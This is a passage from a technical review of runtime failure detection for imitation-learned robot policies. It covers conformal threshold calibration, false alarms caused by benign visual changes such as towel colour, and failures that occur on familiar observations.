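Ten successes are too few for a 5% false-alarm target, because the formula gives k = 11 and there are only ten values. The highest usable threshold is the largest of the ten maxima, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/11, or about 9%. For any lower target, the threshold would have to be infinite, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. A target of α requires at least 1/α − 1 successes, which is 9 for 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten successes for each of their two real tasks and averaged the results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but ten successes are enough only for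 the 10% target.

### A threshold that changes during the rollout

To avoid false alarms, a constant threshold must be above the highest score in a normal rollout. Römer and colleagues found that scores vary considerably within a rollout and are often lowest at the start. If the score normally peaks as the gripper closes on a nut, a threshold set by that peak will miss a smaller but abnormal rise during the approach.

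Functional conformal prediction solves this by treating each rollout's whole score curve as one data point. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the version that both robotics groups use. The designer splits the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ(t) at each time t and a width w(t), which can be constant or can follow how much the scores normally vary at that time. For each rollout j in the second group, the designer finds the largest excess over the average, measured in units of the width:

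Dⱼ = maxₜ [sⱼ(t) − μ(t)] / w(t)

The k-th smallest of these values is q, where k comes from the same formula as before. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + q w(t).

Each curve has become a single number, so the same ranking argument applies, and a new success stays below the threshold for its whole length with probability at least 1 − α. Diquigiovanni and colleagues use the absolute difference from the average, which gives a band with two edges, but a monitor needs only the upper one. (Xu and colleagues' appendix prints the difference as μ(t) minus the score, which would measure unusually low scores. Anyone working from that appendix should check the sign.)

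The band needs more data, because only the successes used to set its width count towards the minimum. Xu and colleagues used a 5% target throughout. For the flow-matching policy on Square, they had 269 successes for the average and 629 for the width. In their towel-folding and spill-cleaning experiments on a real robot, five of the eight bands used 12 to 18 successes for the width, fewer than the 19 that a 5% target requires.

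A common shortcut is to set a separate threshold for each time step. The risk of a false alarm then grows with each step, and Diquigiovanni and colleagues warn that the coverage over a whole curve can fall far below the target. Römer and colleagues tried all three types of threshold with their full monitor, FIPER, which also uses a score based on the policy's actions.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average detection time |
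| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

The band and the per-step threshold have the same balanced accuracy, 78%. The per-step threshold raises alarms earlier and misses fewer failures, but it has no guarantee and interrupts about twice as many successful runs.

A band can also help a slow monitor detect failures sooner. STAC, which checks whether successive action chunks agree, originally compared a running total with a constant threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced that threshold with a band, STAC's average detection time on Square fell from step 352 to step 119.

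### What the guarantee covers

Conformal calibration limits false alarms on new successful rollouts from the calibration distribution, but not missed failures. A monitor that scored each rollout with one random number would satisfy a 10% limit on false alarms while catching only 10% of the failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data.

The target false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 rollouts, and the monitor has a 10% false-alarm rate and catches 70 of the 100 failures. Then 90 of its 160 alarms are false.

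The ranking argument also fails when the setting changes. After someone moves the camera, replaces the objects or retrains the policy, a new success is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. In the table above, the constant threshold interrupted 13% of the successes and the band interrupted 16%, although the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. Most of the simulated test rollouts had altered objects or layouts, so the guarantee didn't apply to them.

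Even in an unchanged setting, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. In experiments from *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), many predictors calibrated on individual datasets exceeded the target error rate, although the average met it. In the example with 19 successes, the binomial distribution gives a 42% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. With 629 successes and a 5% target, the true rate would usually be within a percentage point or two of the target.

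The calibration rollouts should also be separate from the data used to train the score. Römer and colleagues trained RND and calibrated its threshold on the same rollouts, though they acknowledge that the proof requires separate ones. A predictor is likely to have lower errors on its training data than on new successes, which would make the threshold too low, but they report that reusing the rollouts worked well in their experiments. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by training their scores on the human demonstrations and calibrating on the policy's own successes. Their threshold therefore also allows for differences between the policy's movements and the demonstrators', which rarely match exactly.

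Designers who have examples of what the monitor should reject can set the threshold between the scores of those examples and the scores of the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language-model planner sometimes requests impossible skills, such as picking up a table. The detector measures how much several value-estimating networks disagree. Disagreement was about ten times larger on examples of impossible requests than on the training data, which left a wide gap for the threshold. But this method requires designers to anticipate the problem, and Xu and colleagues argue that robot failures are too varied to list.

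### FAIL-Detect in simulation

Xu and colleagues combined a novelty score with a time-varying band in a system called FAIL-Detect. They compared nine scores, including the three above and STAC, on the Robomimic tasks Square, Transport, Can and Tool Hang. They ran the flow-matching policy 1,000 times per task under familiar conditions and 2,000 times with the camera raised 10 cm after step 50, or after step 15 on Can, where rollouts are shorter. They calibrated every threshold only on successful rollouts under familiar conditions.

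The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy. Xu and colleagues report the two camera conditions separately, and a monitor that detected only the camera's movement would get 50% in both, so these scores must have detected something about the failures themselves. A designer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect less than 76%, because that average uses whichever score turned out best in each setting.

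The methods were compared on two accuracy measures in each of eight settings, for 16 comparisons in total. LogpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of them, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. LogpZO came first in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures) and RND in 2.

LogpZO's lead depends partly on the second measure, weighted accuracy, which is

β × (true positive rate) + (1 − β) × (true negative rate)

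where β is the share of rollouts that succeed. When a policy usually succeeds, nearly all the weight goes to catching failures, and false alarms hardly count. On familiar Can rollouts, with their 98% success rate, a monitor that flagged every rollout would have a weighted accuracy of 98%. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO does especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND is better balanced between failures and successes. For a robot whose false alarms are costly, RND may be the better choice.

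LogpZO is also fast, taking about 0.04 seconds per time step on Square, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 action chunks each time. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow.

One reported limitation is that the learned scores sometimes tracked simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more than the images. On Square this can work well, since a gripper that has lost the nut may close further than one still holding it. It could also help explain why thresholds from familiar rollouts still worked after the camera moved, because the gripper reading doesn't depend on the camera. But when the gripper has released the nut and left it resting at an angle on the peg, the evidence of failure is mostly in the image, and a score that tracks the gripper would miss it.

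### When successful behaviour is enough of a reference

Xu and colleagues train and calibrate their failure monitor without failure data. The monitor detects novelty relative to successful behaviour, and the designer assumes that novelty means failure.

The assumption is reasonable if failures soon look different from successes in the features the score uses, and if the calibration rollouts already include the harmless variation the robot will encounter. A robot that fits the same part in a closed cell, with fixed lights and a fixed camera, nearly meets both conditions. Little else in the scene changes, so if the score rises when the robot drops the part, the drop is probably the cause. A robot that works in people's homes will encounter new towels, tables and lighting every day, and its calibration rollouts can't include them all.

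A designer can check whether harmless variation sets off the alarm without recording any failures, by running the policy where it will be deployed and counting the alarms on successful rollouts. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, five or more alarms in 30 successes would occur less than 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the calibration rollouts don't represent the deployment site. Measuring how many failures the monitor misses is harder because it requires recorded failures. Xu and colleagues could measure their monitor's accuracy only because their simulated flow-matching policy had failed more than 2,000 times.

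## False alarms from visual changes that do not affect the task

New towels and lighting cause trouble because a novelty score responds to every change that its features encode, while the policy's success depends on only some of those changes. Suppose a change in the scene shifts the policy's embedding of an observation by Δh. A distance-based score tends to rise with the length of Δh. If the change is small, the action chunk shifts by

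ΔA ≈ J Δh

where J holds the sensitivity of each action to each number in the embedding, with the policy's random noise held fixed. When J Δh is zero, the robot moves as it would have anyway, but the score still goes up.

An observation can change in many ways without changing the robot's actions. In a towel-folding experiment by Xu and colleagues, the observation has 4,176 numbers and the action chunk has 320, so to a first approximation, at least 3,856 independent directions in the observation have no effect on the actions. Training doesn't force the encoder to discard them. If every towel in the demonstrations is white or grey, an encoder that passes on the colour can fit the demonstrations as well as one that doesn't.

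A towel's colour doesn't change which movements are right, and neither does a spatula beside it, unless the spatula is in the way. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) lists other benign novelties: a fly landing on the table, a person walking past in the background, and stray screws on a soldering bench.

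### The crumpled towel and the green towel

Xu and colleagues tested their monitor, FAIL-Detect, on a real two-armed robot. In one task, the robot folds a flat red towel twice and pushes it to a corner of the table. For the unfamiliar version, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula to its right. A photo caption describes both changes as absent from the training data.

In the other task, a cup has fallen over and spilled its contents. The right arm stands the cup up while the left arm picks up a towel, wipes the surface and puts the towel back. All the towels in training were white or grey, and the unfamiliar version used a green one.

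| Task | Policy | Success, familiar | Success, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold the towel | Flow matching | 96% | 58% |
| Clean up the spill | Diffusion | 82% | 52% |
| Clean up the spill | Flow matching | 90% | 76% |

(Each figure comes from 50 rollouts except the 90%, which comes from 20. Xu and colleagues deliberately included all the failures in that smaller set, so the true rate is probably higher.)

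The altered scenes made failure more likely, but most rollouts still succeeded. When Xu and colleagues used thresholds set from successful rollouts in the familiar scenes, most of their scores became less accurate. In some cases the monitor flagged every rollout, giving a true negative rate of zero. With the green towel and the flow-matching policy, a monitor that flagged every rollout would stop 38 that would have succeeded to catch 12 failures.

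The green towel is the cleaner of the two tests, since only the colour should have changed. A crumpled towel needs different first movements from a flat one, which makes the task partly harder. That test also included a spatula, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the alarms.

### Slow and jerky successes

Xu and colleagues suggest that the monitor was partly right. They write that the robot was often slow or jittery even when it succeeded in the altered scenes, and that perhaps those rollouts should count as failures.

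Slowness could cause an alarm because the threshold varies with time. If a robot is still making the first fold when the calibration rollouts had reached the second, the detector compares it with the wrong stage of the task. Rolland and colleagues avoid this by matching each observation to the most similar moment in the demonstrations before applying a threshold.

But Xu and colleagues don't report completion times or measure jitter for these real successes, and their simulations give some evidence that slowness is not the whole explanation. Successful Square rollouts took an average of 195 steps after the camera moved, compared with 151 before, yet thresholds from the familiar setting still worked well. logpZO, the score that did best overall, uses only the two latest observations and no actions, so it has little information about jerky motion, whereas the green towel is in view for most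 of the task.

To test whether the alarms respond to the towel's colour or to poor movement, the designer could take the video of a successful rollout with a white towel, recolour the towel green, and compute the scores again. The robot's movements are identical in both versions, so any increase in the scores must come from the colour. The timing of the alarms would also help, because an alarm before the robot has moved can't be a response to poor movement.

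The designer should decide before the test whether a clumsy success deserves an alarm, because relabelling successes as failures after the monitor has flagged them would make almost any false alarm look correct. Xu and colleagues defined success in the spill task as a clean surface with the towel back in its place, and these rollouts met that definition. If speed and smoothness matter, the definition can include limits on time or jerk.

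### A separate threshold for each setting

Xu and colleagues also tried setting the threshold by calibrating on successful rollouts from the altered scene. This setting-dependent threshold allows for the higher scores that a green towel produces, and it improved the results on the real robot.

Setting a new threshold also requires new data every time. The crumpled-towel threshold used 17 successes, which takes about 29 attempts at a 58% success rate. The green-towel threshold for the flow-matching policy used 20 successes, or about 26 attempts. The robot has no usable monitor during these attempts, even though it is failing more often than usual. Neither threshold used enough successes to guarantee the 5% false-alarm target.

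The evidence for the improvement is also limited. The crumpled-towel test had 12 successful rollouts out of 20, so one more false alarm would lower the true negative rate by 8 percentage points. Selecting the right threshold would also require identifying which setting the robot is in.

### Which changes hurt policies

Whether an alarm about a new towel is false depends on how much new towels hurt the policy. Several groups have measured such effects one factor at a time. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on more than 115,000 demonstrations and had a mobile robot pick up requested objects.

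| Change | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera direction | 45.8% |

The rates with changes come from 24 or 36 attempts each, too few to rank backgrounds, lighting and distractors reliably, but the gap between those three and the last two is clear. The researchers used the same patterned paper for backgrounds and table textures. It lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points on the wall behind the workspace and by 39 on the table. The pattern is equally novel in both places, so a score that measured only its novelty would treat a nearly harmless change and a very harmful one alike.

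Training data also affect which visual changes are hardest. New backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors in Xie and colleagues' simulated tasks but not on the real robot, perhaps because the real robot's demonstrations had included many backgrounds. When they increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the largest drop in success rate shrank from about 40 percentage points to less than 10.

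*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares newer policies on a simulated benchmark of the same name, which alters standard manipulation tasks along seven dimensions. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table shows success rates for six of the ten VLAs tested, and the average is over all ten. "Background" here includes the texture of the simulated table as well as the rest of the scene.

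| Policy | Unaltered | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
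| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 60.9 |

Changes to camera position and starting pose hurt performance most on average. Both alter the geometry that connects what the robot sees to how it should move. The layout column combines two changes that Fei and colleagues also tested separately. Adding distractor objects barely affected five of the policies, but moving the target object badly hurt the policies' performance.

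They also replaced the external camera's image with a completely black one. Three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. An alarm triggered by this extremely unfamiliar image would have been false roughly half the time.

Results from 2026 are better but still uneven. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six more recent models on the same benchmark and found average success rates of 58% with camera changes and 60% with changes to the robot. The models were largely robust to new lighting. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy, w²VLA, that lost only 1.6 percentage points to lighting changes and 1.1 to background changes, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with altered starting poses and 94.1% with altered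 backgrounds, but its model still has difficulty with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene.

### The same change with a different policy

Because of these differences, no list of task-irrelevant changes holds for every policy. With the same task, table and lamp, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the lighting changed would be close to ideal for OpenVLA, where it would interrupt about 4 successes per 100 attempts, but nearly useless for OpenVLA-OFT, where it would interrupt about 86. Similarly, an unusual starting pose is a good reason to stop π0, which then succeeds 6.6% of the time, but a poor reason to stop ΔWAM's policy.

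A monitor designed around one policy can also miss failures when used with another. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 92.4% of attempts with altered backgrounds, so a designer using it might reasonably make the monitor ignore new table textures. If the designer then switches to WorldVLA and keeps the monitor, the monitor will ignore a change under which the new policy succeeds in only 14.5% of attempts.

Retraining can have a similar effect even when the design stays the same. Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four of the benchmark's task groups together. It did better than the original with new lighting (91.6% against 85.8%) but worse with new backgrounds (83.6% against 92.4%). Policies also differed on a real robot in Xu and colleagues' green towel test, where the flow-matching policy succeeded in 76% of attempts and the diffusion policy in 52%.

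A designer therefore has to repeat the measurement after changing the policy. The most informative way is to start the robot from the same initial state with and without the visual change, as *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) does for six policies. Otherwise, the designer could mistake the effect of a harder starting position for the effect of a new towel.

### Using the policy's own features

The towel experiments are evidence that scoring the policy's features instead of raw images, a remedy introduced in the previous section, isn't enough to prevent false alarms. Xu and colleagues computed their scores from image features produced by an encoder trained jointly with the policy, and the monitor still flagged every rollout in some cases.

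Römer and colleagues found that random network distillation on the policy's embedding separated benign novelty from failure better than two other novelty scores. Those two scores also used the policy's embedding, so the choice of features alone does not determine how well a score makes this distinction. One of them, PCA-kmeans, left only 24% of successful rollouts unflagged.

Römer and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding up the score over the last several decision points instead of using only the current score. This should help when someone walks past the camera, but a green towel stays green for the whole rollout, so its effect on the score doesn't average out.

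A more direct approach is to check whether a change affects the policy's actions, which is what J Δh measures. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) does something similar. A vision-language model lists the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task, and the system tests which of them influence the policy's action chunk. It then edits only those parts, for example by painting over a distracting object. The edits are meant to help the policy, but a monitor could use the same test to ignore regions that have no influence. However, the monitor would then also ignore anything the policy should avoid but doesn't react to, such as a glass in the arm's path.

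### Calibrating on more variety

Designers can also include many towels, lamps and tables in a single calibration set. This avoids the need to identify the setting, but it raises the threshold in every setting. In a hypothetical example, successful rollouts reach a score of 10 with familiar white towels and 30 with green ones, and dropping a towel adds 15. A threshold of 30 avoids false alarms on the green-towel successes, but it misses a dropped white towel, which scores only 25.

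Training the novelty score on the same varied successes should work better, because green towels would then be familiar and score lower. Neither method helps with kinds of variation that the data doesn't include.

### Masking what doesn't matter

The strongest results so far come from restricting the score to the objects involved in the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) scores pairs of objects, such as the gripper and the cup or the cup and the bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model ranks how important each pair is at different stages of successful demonstrations, and the policy learns to predict these rankings while it runs. Each pair has its own novelty detector, based on random network distillation. The monitor raises an alarm only if a pair's score exceeds its threshold and the pair's predicted importance is above 0.5.

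The test covered 178 rollouts of three real tasks: putting an object in a bowl, standing a cup upright, and pouring a ball from a cup. Some rollouts had objects in new positions, and some had unrelated objects in the background. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version of the monitor | Failures caught | Successes interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score for the whole scene | 55 of 135 | 23 of 43 |
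| Object pairs, all treated as important | 116 of 135 | 30 of 43 |
| Object pairs, only when important | 79 of 135 | 5 of 43 |

False alarms fell because the method ignored pairs of objects that weren't important at that moment, not because it looked at pairs. Ignoring those pairs also meant missing 37 failures that the ungated version caught, but balanced accuracy still rose from 58.1% to 73.4%. The best existing method tested reached 65.2%. The whole-scene version scored below chance, so it is a weak baseline, and comparing against it probably exaggerates the benefit of using pairs.

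The results also don't show how the monitor would handle a green towel, because the tests varied only positions and background objects. Its detectors use points in space without colour, so a new colour should have little direct effect on the scores. Schneider and colleagues note that their monitor can miss small errors in an object's position and failures involving objects that aren't on its list.

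Simpler masks have the same weakness. Rolland and colleagues divide the image into patches and let the user exclude regions that aren't critical. They raise an alarm only when enough of the patches look abnormal, and they use a language model to judge the anomalies that remain. A fly on the table therefore need not stop the robot, but the monitor might also miss a small, important error. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) warns that cutting a policy's input down to selected objects can remove an obstacle, a supporting surface or another robot's arm. Masking a monitor's input carries the same risk, because unexpected objects are the easiest to mask out and are among the likelier causes of a collision.

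## Failures on familiar observations

A policy can also fail on familiar observations, and a novelty score doesn't flag these failures. Published results don't directly show how often this happens, because "in-distribution failure" can mean failure from a familiar starting condition, in a familiar environment or on a familiar current observation.

### Three meanings of "familiar"

In the Square task, the starting condition is familiar if the nut and the arm begin in positions like those in the demonstrations. The environment is familiar if the table, cameras, lighting and physical properties of the objects match those in training. The current observation is familiar if what the robot senses at that moment resembles something in the training data. When the robot drops the nut, the observation becomes unfamiliar, but the rollout will still be listed in a results table as an in-distribution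 failure because the start and the environment are familiar.

Researchers usually control how a test starts and the environment it runs in. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), for example, separates nominal conditions from tests with changes to the robot station or the objects, and uses 200 simulated and 50 real starting conditions per task. "Nominal" describes how a rollout begins, but whether novelty could have predicted a failure depends on what the robot was observing when the policy made its error.

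### Failure rates under training conditions

On short tasks with familiar starts and environments, good policies fail in roughly 2% to 25% of attempts. Xu and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded in 98% of attempts on Can, 93% on Square, 84% on Transport and 82% on Tool Hang, with 125 rollouts per task. The rates given earlier for their flow-matching policy, and for the VLAs that Fei and colleagues tested on unchanged scenes, are in the same range.

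Failure is much more common on long tasks. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors' policies control a simulated two-armed mobile robot doing household activities. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the 2025 winner, a version of π0.5 trained on 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks. The organisers drew new object positions and robot poses from the same distribution as the demonstrations and added no new kinds of object. The starts were still somewhat less familiar than this suggests, because the demonstrations were unintentionally biased towards easier instances. The winner fully completed 12.4% of the held-out attempts, and the runner-up 11.4%.

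The team's next policy did better but still failed often. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its average score on the same 50 tasks rose from 26.0% to 37.1%, despite a time limit that was a quarter shorter. The score gives partial credit for each goal condition the robot satisfies. Across all 100 tasks in the 2026 competition, the policy averaged 39.2%, scoring at least 75% on 13 tasks and zero on 8.

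The team labelled the reasons for failure in 15 of the 2025 tasks. Around a third were dexterity problems, where the robot couldn't reliably pick up or release an object. The next most common were errors in the order of steps, such as stopping too early, followed by "confusion", which the team thought was probably due to unfamiliar states. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, also found that first contact with objects, especially grasping, caused most failures on real robots, even in scenes that closely matched training. In *ProgVLA* (2026), obstruction by other objects caused 10 of 32 failures on a real robot, and the gripper didn't open in time in another 8. The obstructing objects may have been in unfamiliar arrangements, so those 10 aren't clear cases of failure on familiar observations.

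These labels describe only what the robot did wrong, so for several of the reported failures the table adds a judgement about whether the robot was seeing something new.

| Reported failure | Observation at the error | Observation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper closes beside an object | Familiar, if the approach was normal | Unfamiliar, with the gripper closed on nothing |
| Nut slips out during the lift | Familiar, if the grip looked normal | Unfamiliar, with the nut on the table |
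| Policy stops before the task is done | Familiar | Often still familiar |
| Policy freezes or moves at random after a missed grasp | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

The BEHAVIOR team found that missed grasps were among the most common failures across all tasks. The demonstrations almost never showed the gripper reopening after it missed an object, so the robot got stuck. The team added a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in that task's demonstrations. This is in effect a novelty check on a single number. It multiplied the score by 2.2 in a small test of 39 attempts on 13 tasks. The rule helps the robot try again, but only after the grasp has failed.

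### Bad samples and wavering

A generative policy can produce different action chunks from the same observation. Xu and colleagues list poor sampling as a cause of failure separate from unfamiliar observations. If one sample leads to a good grasp and another to a miss, a score computed only from the observation is the same for both, so no threshold on that score can separate the success from the failure.

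Rare bad samples can add up to many failures. Suppose 0.5% of chunks are bad enough to ruin a Square rollout. An average-length attempt has 19 decision points, so about 9% of rollouts would include at least one such chunk. This is close to the flow-matching policy's actual failure rate of 10%, although nobody has shown that bad samples are the main cause.

A policy can also switch back and forth between two good plans. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side but jitters between the two. The paper discusses this mainly as a response to unfamiliar conditions, but it can also happen in a familiar scene. Where half the demonstrations go left and half go right, two independently sampled chunks will go in different directions half the time. The robot may hit the obstacle if it has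 already started left and the next chunk goes right.

Longer chunks reduce this risk because the policy makes fewer separate choices. The BEHAVIOR team also linked successive chunks. Their policy generated 30 actions, executed 26, and used the last four to guide the start of the next chunk.

### Precision and hidden physical properties

Some steps need more precision than the policy has. On the 2025 tasks where the winning policy never succeeded, the difficulty was usually a single step, often one that human operators also found hard. If the policy's placement errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm and a peg tolerates errors of up to 3 mm, about 13% of placements will miss. In a camera image 224 pixels wide that covers 60 cm of the table, each pixel covers 2.7 mm, so a hit and a miss may differ by about one pixel before contact.

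Other failures depend on properties that a camera can't measure. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of mass m only if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the friction between finger and object and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 100 g object with μ = 0.5 needs about 1 newton per finger, but an oily one with μ = 0.2 needs about 2.5. A gripper that applies 2 newtons will hold the first and drop the second, even if they look identical. If all the training objects were dry, the oily object makes the environment unfamiliar while the observation stays familiar.

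An observation also may not show what the robot has already done. In a BEHAVIOR task that involves turning on a radio, picking the radio up looks the same as putting it back at the end. The winning policy therefore tracked the stage of the task, and usually moved to the next stage only when at least two of its last three predictions agreed.

### Misleading cues

A policy can also choose its actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that can see the car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the demonstrations, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so with the light off, it never starts braking.

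Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal this problem, because the light and the braking still occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and video games. All the policies predicted the held-out actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or failed completely.

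The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment that compared policies with and without information about the car's past path. Adding this history improved prediction on held-out data (perplexity, a measure of error, fell from 0.989 to 0.834), but the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the drop in distance is the clearer result.

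The braking error begins on a familiar observation, since the demonstrations contain frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, just before the driver brakes. A moment later the pedestrian is closer and the light is still off, which does not occur in the demonstrations. A novelty score could rise then, but the car has less room to stop.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs:

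π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of input variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros that switches each variable on or off. They then search for the best G by asking an expert about situations where versions of the policy disagree, or by running the versions and comparing their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting state to find inputs that the policy can safely ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert. They test it on two simple simulated control problems.

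Recent work has found that current policies also rely on misleading cues. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour, and a diffusion policy learned the association. The policy reached 84% success after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. A different method, which trained classifiers to separate failed states from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

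*CofactVLA* (2026) argues that a prominent object or a familiar layout can determine a VLA's action and override the instruction. Suppose a kitchen scene in the training data nearly always came with an instruction to pick up the cup. When asked for the plate, the policy may pick up the cup because the scene is familiar, and a novelty score based on the images would be low. *What Matters, When?* (2026) examines which visual cues mislead a policy and when the resulting error begins to affect its behaviour.

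### Copied pauses

The previous action is an especially common misleading cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the example of a driver waiting at a red light. If the driver brakes for 50 frames and then accelerates for 50, repeating the previous action is correct 98 times out of 99. The one error occurs when the light turns green, so a policy that learned this rule would never start moving.

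To test whether cloned policies were copying their own past actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six of their simulated control tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the cloned policy was one-eighth of that for the expert. Policies with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward, and some policies cloned for a running robot never moved it from its resting position.

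*BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, partly because adding history often makes them perform worse. Policies without history can't copy past actions in this way, but they also can't distinguish picking up the radio from putting it back.

A policy that acts on a single observation can also learn to pause. Many BEHAVIOR demonstrations ended with idle frames after the task was complete, and the 2025 team found that these made the policy more likely to stop early. Larchenko and colleagues left those frames out of training in 2026. A robot that stops early can be hard to detect with a novelty score because observations of a motionless robot are familiar. A time-varying threshold might help, but only if the score is normally lower at that point in the rollout.

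### A nut slips from the gripper

This invented timeline uses the Square set-up, in which the policy takes a new observation every eight steps. The nut slips at step 90.

| Step | Event | What the robot observes | Likely novelty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | Fingers close slightly off-centre | A nut between the fingers, as in many demonstrations | Normal |
| 80 | Arm lifts the nut | The nut moving with the gripper | Normal |
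| 88 | Friction is barely enough to hold it | Almost the same view, perhaps with a slight tilt | Normal |
| 90 | Nut slips | No new observation until the current actions finish | Unchanged |
| 96 | Arm continues without the nut | The nut on the table and the fingers closed further | High |

The late rise matches Xu and colleagues' Square example from the first section. In Transport, their score also jumps when the hammer slips as one arm passes it to the other. These individual examples don't establish how often a score rises earlier. If the grip were further off-centre than any in training, for instance, the score could rise at step 64 and predict the failure.

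An alarm at step 96 can still save the remaining 304 steps, but it can't prevent the drop. Scoring every camera frame would shorten the delay, though a nut falls 10 cm in only 0.14 seconds.

### The limit on early warnings

Let q be the share of failures that have no unusual observations beforehand. More precisely, in these rollouts the novelty scores before the failure follow the same distribution as in successful rollouts over the same steps. A monitor with false-alarm rate α will flag at most a share α of them in time. The share of all failures that it can catch before they happen is therefore at most

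(1 − q) + qα

If q is 50% and α is 5%, the limit is 52.5%, even if the monitor catches all the other failures early. Lowering the threshold raises the limit only by allowing more false alarms.

The breakdowns above don't give q, because their labels don't record when the observation became unfamiliar. For example, if all the dexterity failures in BEHAVIOR and no others were of this kind, q would be about a third and the limit about 68%. The limit no longer applies after a failure, because the result can be easy to see, such as a nut on the table.

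### Better features and touch

The observations may seem familiar only because the monitor's features are too coarse. Features that preserved small differences in grip could reveal an off-centre nut that the policy's encoder treats as normal. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch and sound. A fingertip sensor could detect an unusual weight or a nut starting to slip before it comes loose, which would reduce q. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) scores reaching, stable grasping and task success separately, which helps identify failures that begin in the grip.

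But a lack of touch sensing would not explain every grasping failure. On 14 BEHAVIOR tasks, Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, control the robot through software tools. Astra received camera images with depth and the robot's state, but no contact or force readings. It scored 63.9% on average, and the learned policy scored 10.8%. The comparison favours Astra, which had practised the tasks in simulation and could plan while the simulation waited. The team also chose the tasks partly because Astra did better on them. Still, a lack of touch sensing can't have been the main obstacle on these tasks.

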